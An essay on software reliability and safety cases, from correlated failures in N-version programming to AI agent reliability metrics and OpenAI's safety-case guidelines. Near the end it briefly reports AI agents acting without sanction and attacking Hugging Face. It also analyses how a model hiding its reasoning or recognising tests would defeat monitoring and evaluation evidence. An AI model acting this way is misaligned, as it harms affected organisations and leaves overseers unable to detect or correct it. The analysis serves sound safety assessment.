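Eckhardt and Lee consider inputs whose difficulty varies more gradually, with a typical program failing on two in 10,000. They had no data on real difficulty, so they guessed how it varies. If the programs failed independently, five that vote would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one. When difficulty varies this way, they are only about 100 times as reliable, and it takes 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion.

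Adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60 percent of programs fail on a particular input, a program chosen at random has a 60 percent chance of getting it wrong, and a majority of three has a 65 percent chance. As more programs are added, the chance approaches 100 percent because most programs fail on that input.

### A fleet of identical cars

Copies of one program are the extreme case, since any input that always makes one copy fail makes all of them fail. Suppose 1,000 cars in one region have the same braking controller, and each has to make one emergency stop a day. On one evening in 10,000, about once in 27 years, every car has to brake under a low sun on a wet road. Controller A fails at random on one stop in 10,000, while controller B fails on every stop that evening and on no others.

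| Expected failures in the fleet | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary day | 0.1 | 0 |
| On the evening with a low sun and a wet road | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Over 10,000 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The consequences differ even though the totals are equal. Hospitals can treat the victims of one collision every ten days, but a thousand collisions in one evening would overwhelm them. A manufacturer using controller A would also have years of small accidents in which to find and repair the controller's faults.

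Controller B's record would look better until the bad evening. In a year without one, the fleet makes 365,000 stops and none fails. A tester who treated those stops as independent would claim a failure rate below one in 122,000, although the true rate is one in 10,000. The thousand stops on any one day happen in much the same conditions, so the fleet has provided only 365 independent trials for this fault. From those, the tester can claim only that less than about 0.8 percent of evenings are bad. A large fleet collects evidence quickly about faults that strike cars one at a time, but much more slowly about conditions that affect them all at once.

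Companies also run many copies of the same AI model. In July 2026, many copies of one model joined in the same unsanctioned action.

### Language models that share mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many programs from one specification, which used to cost too much for most projects. A vote among programs or answers from different models may protect against errors, depending on how often the models make the same mistake.

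*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If a question has three wrong answers, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. In the study, errors were correlated, and substantially more so between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

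Voting among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would reach about 95 percent by majority vote.

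At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The study takes this to mean that the group "knows" the answer even though no vote can extract it. That seems too generous, because fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one about 99 percent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the models' correlation almost unchanged.

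If three forecasters have errors of the same typical size, which average out to zero, and each pair has a correlation of r, the average squared error of their combined forecast is

(1 + 2r)/3

times that of a single forecaster. Independent forecasters would cut it by two-thirds, and people with a correlation of 0.2 would cut it by about half. At 0.77 the reduction is only 15 percent.

Some of this correlation may come from unpredictable questions rather than shared mistakes. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. The comparison with people is fair only if the people answered similarly unpredictable questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently, but the finding that accurate models share more errors gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more varied.

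### What different versions can still do

Joint failures reduce the benefit of redundancy without removing it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000 for single programs and 4 in 100,000 for groups of three, about 18 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been more than 600 times better than single programs. In the NASA experiment, groups of three were about 30 times better. Knight and Leveson said that engineers should not rely on the method for extremely high reliability, but they never said to avoid it. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting helps on average as long as no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail.

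Industry experience is encouraging but hard to interpret. Littlewood and colleagues found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs, including those on several Airbus models. But nobody knows how many such failures single programs of the same quality would have had. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes are a serious gap in the protection that diverse programs give, since any number of programs that correctly followed the A320's braking rule would have kept the spoilers shut at Warsaw.

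Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the programs come from the same pool of programmers and methods. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They considered what happens when a project makes its teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or design methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for the other. If the two methods produce programs with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the chance of a joint failure is

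p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Because it can be negative, unlike a variance, deliberately different programs can in theory do better than independent ones. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for redundant hardware, whose components can also fail together when conditions are harsh for all of them.

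In the earlier example, suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard for each method, and that no input is hard for both. The two programs then never fail together. But if a tenth of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the programs fail together once in a million demands, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. To match the independent rate, the methods could share only one in 1,000 of their hard inputs. Using different methods is a sensible way to reduce joint failures, but an engineer who wants to claim a particular rate of joint failure has to know how far the hard inputs overlap.

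### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains their reasoning. Channel A does the system's normal work and is too complicated for anyone to believe it has no faults. Channel B does little except put the system into a safe state when A fails dangerously. In a reactor, for example, B might shut the plant down when the temperature passes a limit. A program that simple might have no faults.

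The calculation uses the chance that A fails on a demand, p_A, and the chance that B is not perfect, p_B. If B is perfect, the system is safe whatever A does. If B is not perfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the most pessimistic assumption, which is that B fails every time A does. The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most

p_A × p_B

The multiplication is sound here because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Multiplying two failure rates is misleading when both channels may fail on the same hard inputs. But if B is perfect, it never fails, and if it is imperfect, the calculation already assumes that it fails whenever A does.

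The assessor still has to estimate both numbers, and a single mistake could make both estimates wrong. If the engineers misunderstood what the plant needed, A might fail and B might be faulty for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a chance C that one common cause defeats both channels, which gives

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. In the worked example, both are one in 1,000. C is one in 100,000, the lowest figure that the British nuclear industry lets anyone claim for common causes. The result is about 1.1 in 100,000. To support that figure by testing the whole system, a tester would need about 270,000 demands without a failure, compared with 3,000 to support the figure for channel A.

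The figure for channel B comes from mathematical proofs about the program and a judgement of how likely it is that the proof tools are unsound or the formal specification is wrong or incomplete. A track record can't provide this figure, because no number of successes shows that a program is perfect. The judgement is plausible only for a small program. The method also works only if B can put the system into a safe state, which is possible for a reactor but usually not for an aircraft in flight.

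Common causes account for about nine-tenths of the system's chance of failure. If the engineers cut the chance that channel B is imperfect from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the system's chance of failure would fall only from 1.1 to 1.01 in 100,000.

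## What evidence is added to the record before a system is relied on

The figure for channel B, the simple backup in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, came from proofs and expert judgement. Engineers gather similar evidence about many safety-critical systems and present it with the track record in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Such reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

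### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, which should name a harm, a rate and the conditions of use. Suppose the maker of an infusion pump claims that the pump will give a fatal overdose less than once in 10 million uses, in adult wards with trained nurses. Hospitals have used the pump 100,000 times without an overdose. That record supports only a rate below 300 in 10 million, so other evidence has to justify claiming a rate 300 times lower.

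The maker breaks the claim into smaller ones. An overdose might happen because the software calculates the wrong rate, because a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, or because a valve sticks open. For each cause, the maker argues that it is rare enough or that something else will stop it from harming the patient, and attaches the evidence.

In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson wants an outside certifier to be able to check a case with much less effort than it took to build. The certifier should not have to fill gaps with intuition, so the developer has to list every unproven assumption and say who is responsible for it. Jackson also wants claims to be about the world, not about signals inside the machine. The pump's maker should claim that the patient does not receive too much of the drug, not just that the software sends the right command to the motor. He thinks engineers might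 have caught the fault in the A320's braking logic if they had written the requirement in terms of the plane being on the ground instead of sensor readings that usually mean the same thing.

Writing the argument down can also change what the record has to show. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) recounts that the software at Sizewell B originally had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. When people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that one in 1,000 would be enough. For 99 percent confidence, this reduced the necessary test from 46,000 failure-free demands to 4,600. Although the target was relaxed only after it had proved hard to demonstrate, the change was legitimate if the rest of the plant really provided the missing protection. An assessor can check this in a safety case but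 not in a count of failures.

### Working back from the harm

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and work out what would have to go wrong in each case. This shows how bad each kind of failure would be and can reveal failures that would happen together. If a drug pump's software and its separate overdose alarm both take the patient's weight from the same record, one mistyped weight makes both fail, and an engineer can find this in the design before anyone is hurt.

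A hazard list can only include hazards that somebody thinks of. A safeguard against one hazard can also make another worse. At Warsaw, the rule that kept the A320's spoilers from opening in flight delayed their opening on the runway.

### Proof and its limits

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification, or has a particular property, for every input the proof covers. The maker of a drug pump, for example, might prove that its software never commands a rate above the maximum stored for the drug. Tests can't establish this unless they include every input, so a proof is the best available evidence of where a program fails, at least for the kind of failure it concerns.

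A proof is no help if the stored maximum is wrong, and it relies on assumptions about the hardware and the conditions of use. Someone could have proved that the horizontal bias in Ariane 4's software would always fit into 16 bits during the first 40 seconds of flight. That proof would have been correct, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5. However, it would have had to include the trajectory as an assumption, so the Ariane 5 engineers could have seen from it that the trajectory mattered to this line of code.

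Large programs are difficult to analyse in this way. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes how engineers checked the Sizewell B software with Malpas, a tool that examines code without running it. It was probably the largest Malpas analysis anyone had attempted. It found some problems, reportedly none that affected safety, but parts of the program were too complex for the tool. Experts had to judge informally how much this mixed result added to the safety case, because nobody had a method for turning it into a failure rate.

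### Tests aimed at a weakness

Engineers who suspect a particular weakness can test for it directly, which takes far fewer trials than waiting for ordinary use to expose it. Suppose they suspect that one of the braking controllers has trouble with a low sun over a wet road, which occurs on one demand in 10,000. A tester can stage emergency stops in those conditions, and controller B would fail the first one. If a controller completes 300 without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its chance of failure there is below 1 percent, in which case the condition adds less than one in a million to its overall failure rate. Ordinary driving would take about 3 million demands to include 300 such stops.

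Someone has to suspect that the sun might cause failures before they can design a test for it. The failure rate in such tests also doesn't estimate the system's overall failure rate, because testers choose conditions for their difficulty rather than in proportion to how often they occur.

Failures in real use can suggest what to test for. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is the company's own account, but it illustrates how a track record and targeted tests can improve each other.

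### Watching the system in use

Monitoring a system in use can reveal problems that everyone overlooked beforehand, without waiting for the worst outcome. If a fatal overdose requires both a wrong drug delivery rate and a failed alarm, hospitals can count the wrong rates that the alarm catches. If these occur once in 10,000 uses, a record of 100,000 uses will contain about ten, enough to estimate roughly how often they occur. The absence of overdoses could not provide that estimate. Engineers can also investigate the cause of each wrong rate, and if several hospitals report them on the same day, that suggests a shared cause.

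The count is of little use unless the alarm detects most of the wrong rates, and the hospital still needs separate evidence about how often the alarm fails. Monitoring also begins only after people have started to rely on the system, so it can't justify their decision to start.

### What the standards ask for

Official standards for software rely heavily on evidence of how the developers built and checked it. DO-178C, the standard for software in airliners, sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more serious. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is Level A, and software whose failure would have only minor effects is Level D. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The objectives include reviewing the requirements,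 tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and testing the code against it, but none requires a measured failure rate.

At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The A320's spoiler rule has four conditions: weight on each of the two main legs and enough wheel speed on each side. Five well-chosen tests would meet this requirement, while testing every combination would take 16. At least one of the five would put weight on only one leg, as at Warsaw, but the tester would mark the result as correct.

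IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a safety function that acts only on demand should fail dangerously on fewer than one demand in 10,000 on average. Engineers can estimate this figure for hardware from component failure rates. For software, the standard mainly lists techniques, such as formal methods and particular kinds of test, and recommends them more strongly at higher levels.

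Developers who have applied the techniques often then claim the reliability that goes with the level. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is no evidence that using the techniques implies that reliability, and that a good process sometimes produces very unreliable software. The same problem arises in DO-178C, where Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, although it also requires independent checks on more of them. The catastrophic failures that Level A guards against have to be about 100 times rarer than those Level B guards against, but nobody has shown that the extra work makes software 100 times more reliable.

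Jackson cites a radiation therapy machine that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001, partly because of badly engineered software, even though the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it. The case shows that a certificate can't replace direct evidence about overdoses. One case can't show that certification is useless, though, and airliners built under DO-178C and its predecessors have an excellent record.

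### Combining other evidence with a record

Rushby and colleagues suggest how standards without failure rates could still support a claim about failures. In their view, reviews, proofs and a careful process make an assessor more confident that the software has no faults, or at least none that could cause the failure in question. The assessor can express that confidence as a probability and use Bayes's rule to combine it with the track record.

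Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a program has no faults, and believes that if it does have a fault it will fail on one demand in 1,000. The program then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. A program without faults was certain to do this, while a faulty one had a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The probability that the program is faulty is now

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.039

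The expected failure rate is this probability multiplied by one in 1,000, which comes to about 4 in 100,000.

By the 3/n formula, the record alone gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, about 75 times higher. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a limit against an average. An observer who started out ignorant would expect a rate of about one in 1,000 after the same test, so the other evidence has lowered the expected rate by a factor of about 25.

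Most of that improvement comes from the assessor's initial confidence. The expected failure rate was already one in 10,000 before the test, and 1,000 demands without a failure reduced it by a factor of only 2.5.

The two approaches differ even more over long periods. In the formula from Littlewood and Strigini's work on clean periods, an ignorant observer who has seen 1,000 demands without a failure gives the program a 10 percent chance of handling the next 9,000 without one. The assessor gives it 96 percent. If c is the confidence that the program has no faults and q is its failure rate if it has them, the chance of n demands without a failure is

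c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. High enough confidence that the system has no faults can therefore support a claim about a whole fleet's lifetime, which no test of practical length could do.

### The worst belief that fits the evidence

The assessor may have good reasons for the 90 percent confidence but no reason to think that a faulty program would fail on one demand in 1,000. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't have to choose the second number. The method finds the beliefs that give the most pessimistic result while remaining consistent with what the assessor knows. For 90 percent confidence and 1,000 clean demands, the expected rate depends on q as follows.

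| If faulty, the program fails once in | Expected failures per million demands after the test |
|---|---|
| 100 demands | 0.05 |
| 1,000 demands | 39 |
| 10,000 demands | 9 |
| 100,000 demands | 1 |

A fault that causes a failure once in 100 demands would almost certainly have caused one during the test, while one that causes a failure once in 100,000 may well remain but would do little harm. The worst case is very close to one failure in 1,000 demands, the rate assumed in the original example. The assessor can therefore keep the figure of 4 in 100,000 and has to justify only the 90 percent.

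The worst value of q depends on what is being predicted. For the chance of handling the next 9,000 demands without a failure, the worst value is about one in 3,800, which puts that chance at 93 percent, slightly lower than the 96 percent in the example. Rushby and colleagues find that such predictions stay well above the initial confidence as long as the demands already handled without failure make up more than a tenth of all demands, past and future.

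Airliners don't come close to meeting that condition. One type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but it makes about 1,000 test flights before certification. Over so many flights, the worst-case result falls almost to the initial confidence, so the test flights hardly matter.

Rushby and colleagues reply that a regulator needs confidence only about roughly the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they are added to the record and support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. This seems a reasonable description of what regulators do, but the reasoning holds only while the software and its use stay much the same.

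They presented the theory as an explanation of current practice and proposed experiments to test it. In one, certifiers would imagine 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of flawed requirements. Without evidence of this kind, the confidence on which the calculation depends remains an expert's opinion.

### When the confidence is wishful

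That opinion may be too hopeful, and the record does little to correct it. If the assessor should have been only 50 percent confident that the program had no faults, the expected failure rate after the same test would be 27 in 100,000, about seven times higher. The probability of a clean test was 94 percent for the confident assessor and 68 percent for the cautious one, so the result gives little reason to prefer one starting opinion to the other. Conservative inference doesn't help either, because it uses worst-case assumptions for everything except the number the assessor supplied.

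A safety case can also become an exercise in confirmation, because the people who write it usually want the system approved and so have a reason to look for support and stop when they find it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that a competent one would have identified the danger. It also found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Their trust in that record kept them from properly examining what it had left out, which was the purpose of the safety case.

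Developers can reduce this danger by paying someone to attack the argument, and an outside assessor can ask which findings would have made them abandon it. Neither tests the argument as directly as operating experience does. In the example above, a single failure would prove that the program has a fault, even if the reviews and proofs had suggested otherwise, and would raise the expected failure rate from 4 in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A long run without failures can't prove the argument right.

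### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

AI developers have less of this evidence. They have no complete specification of what a language model should do, so there is little to prove a model against, and no comparable AI standard has been in use for decades, as DO-178C has. Researchers have begun by getting more information out of the test record itself. Rabanser and colleagues, who devised the safety score for AI agents, use twelve measures in all, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

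Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. Two agents can both succeed in 80 percent of their attempts and still have different scores. If the first always completes 80 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 20, it scores 1. If the second succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at every task, it scores 0.36. Someone who needed the same task done correctly five times in a row could rely on the first agent for 80 of the tasks, but the second would succeed only about 33 percent of the time on any of them.

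An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for consistency, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Consistency can also be a warning, because a consistent failure is systematic and every copy of the agent is likely to repeat it.

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, reformatted data, and made the agents' software tools fail a fifth of the time. They divided the success rate under each change by the normal success rate. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when instructions were reworded, which testing with only one wording would not have shown.

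To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But if an agent always reports 80 percent confidence and succeeds 80 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. Recent models were generally better than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures on a set of customer-service tasks. On a set of general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, they were not noticeably better, and some of the newest were worse.

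The study covered 15 models from three companies, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results are a better guide than a success rate, but they come from a small set of tasks. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but only 26 remained after removing 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key. Each agent attempted the remaining tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 attempts. Even if all 130 were independent and none included a severe violation, we could conclude only that the rate of severe violations was below about 2 percent. A language model judged the violations, so its errors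 also affect the count.

Rabanser and colleagues have carried out the measurements, and they propose that organisations set minimum scores before letting an agent work unsupervised. They argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

### Safety cases from AI developers

People proposed full safety cases before anyone tried to require them. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, and Anthropic sketched some for a hypothetical model that might be able to help cause a catastrophe and undermine its own monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over such cases as nascent.

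OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, two months after AI agents it was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. In this training, a model learns by receiving rewards for its actions. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is also one reason the six-month steps that might work for an airliner don't transfer easily to AI, where each new model is a new system with no track record.

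The guidelines include several safeguards against a review that only seeks confirmation. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team has to write a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can stop the training. If a new problem such as a security flaw undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected training run at once. Auditors also need enough access to check the evidence. These rules are sensible, but the dissenter and the leaders who can stop the training all work for the company developing the model.

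At the time, OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* says they covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has since introduced safety cases as a process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. This is the company's description of its own procedure, which is weaker evidence than a completed case that outsiders have checked.

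On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards in addition to its own safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they will not have the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

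Apollo will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The four claims correspond closely to the kinds of evidence in an ordinary safety case: how the developers built the system, targeted tests, a track record and monitoring. The claims are not independent. If a model can hide its reasoning, the fourth claim is false. A clean record in use then no longer supports the third, because nobody would have noticed any attempts to misbehave. The tests behind the second claim would also be doubtful, because the model might have recognised them as tests and behaved well. One cause could therefore undermine three of the four claims, and an assessor who treated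 them as independent would be far too confident.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed an industry-wide requirement for companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit on capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that relied on perplexity alone could therefore make a model much more capable without having to show that its safeguards are adequate.
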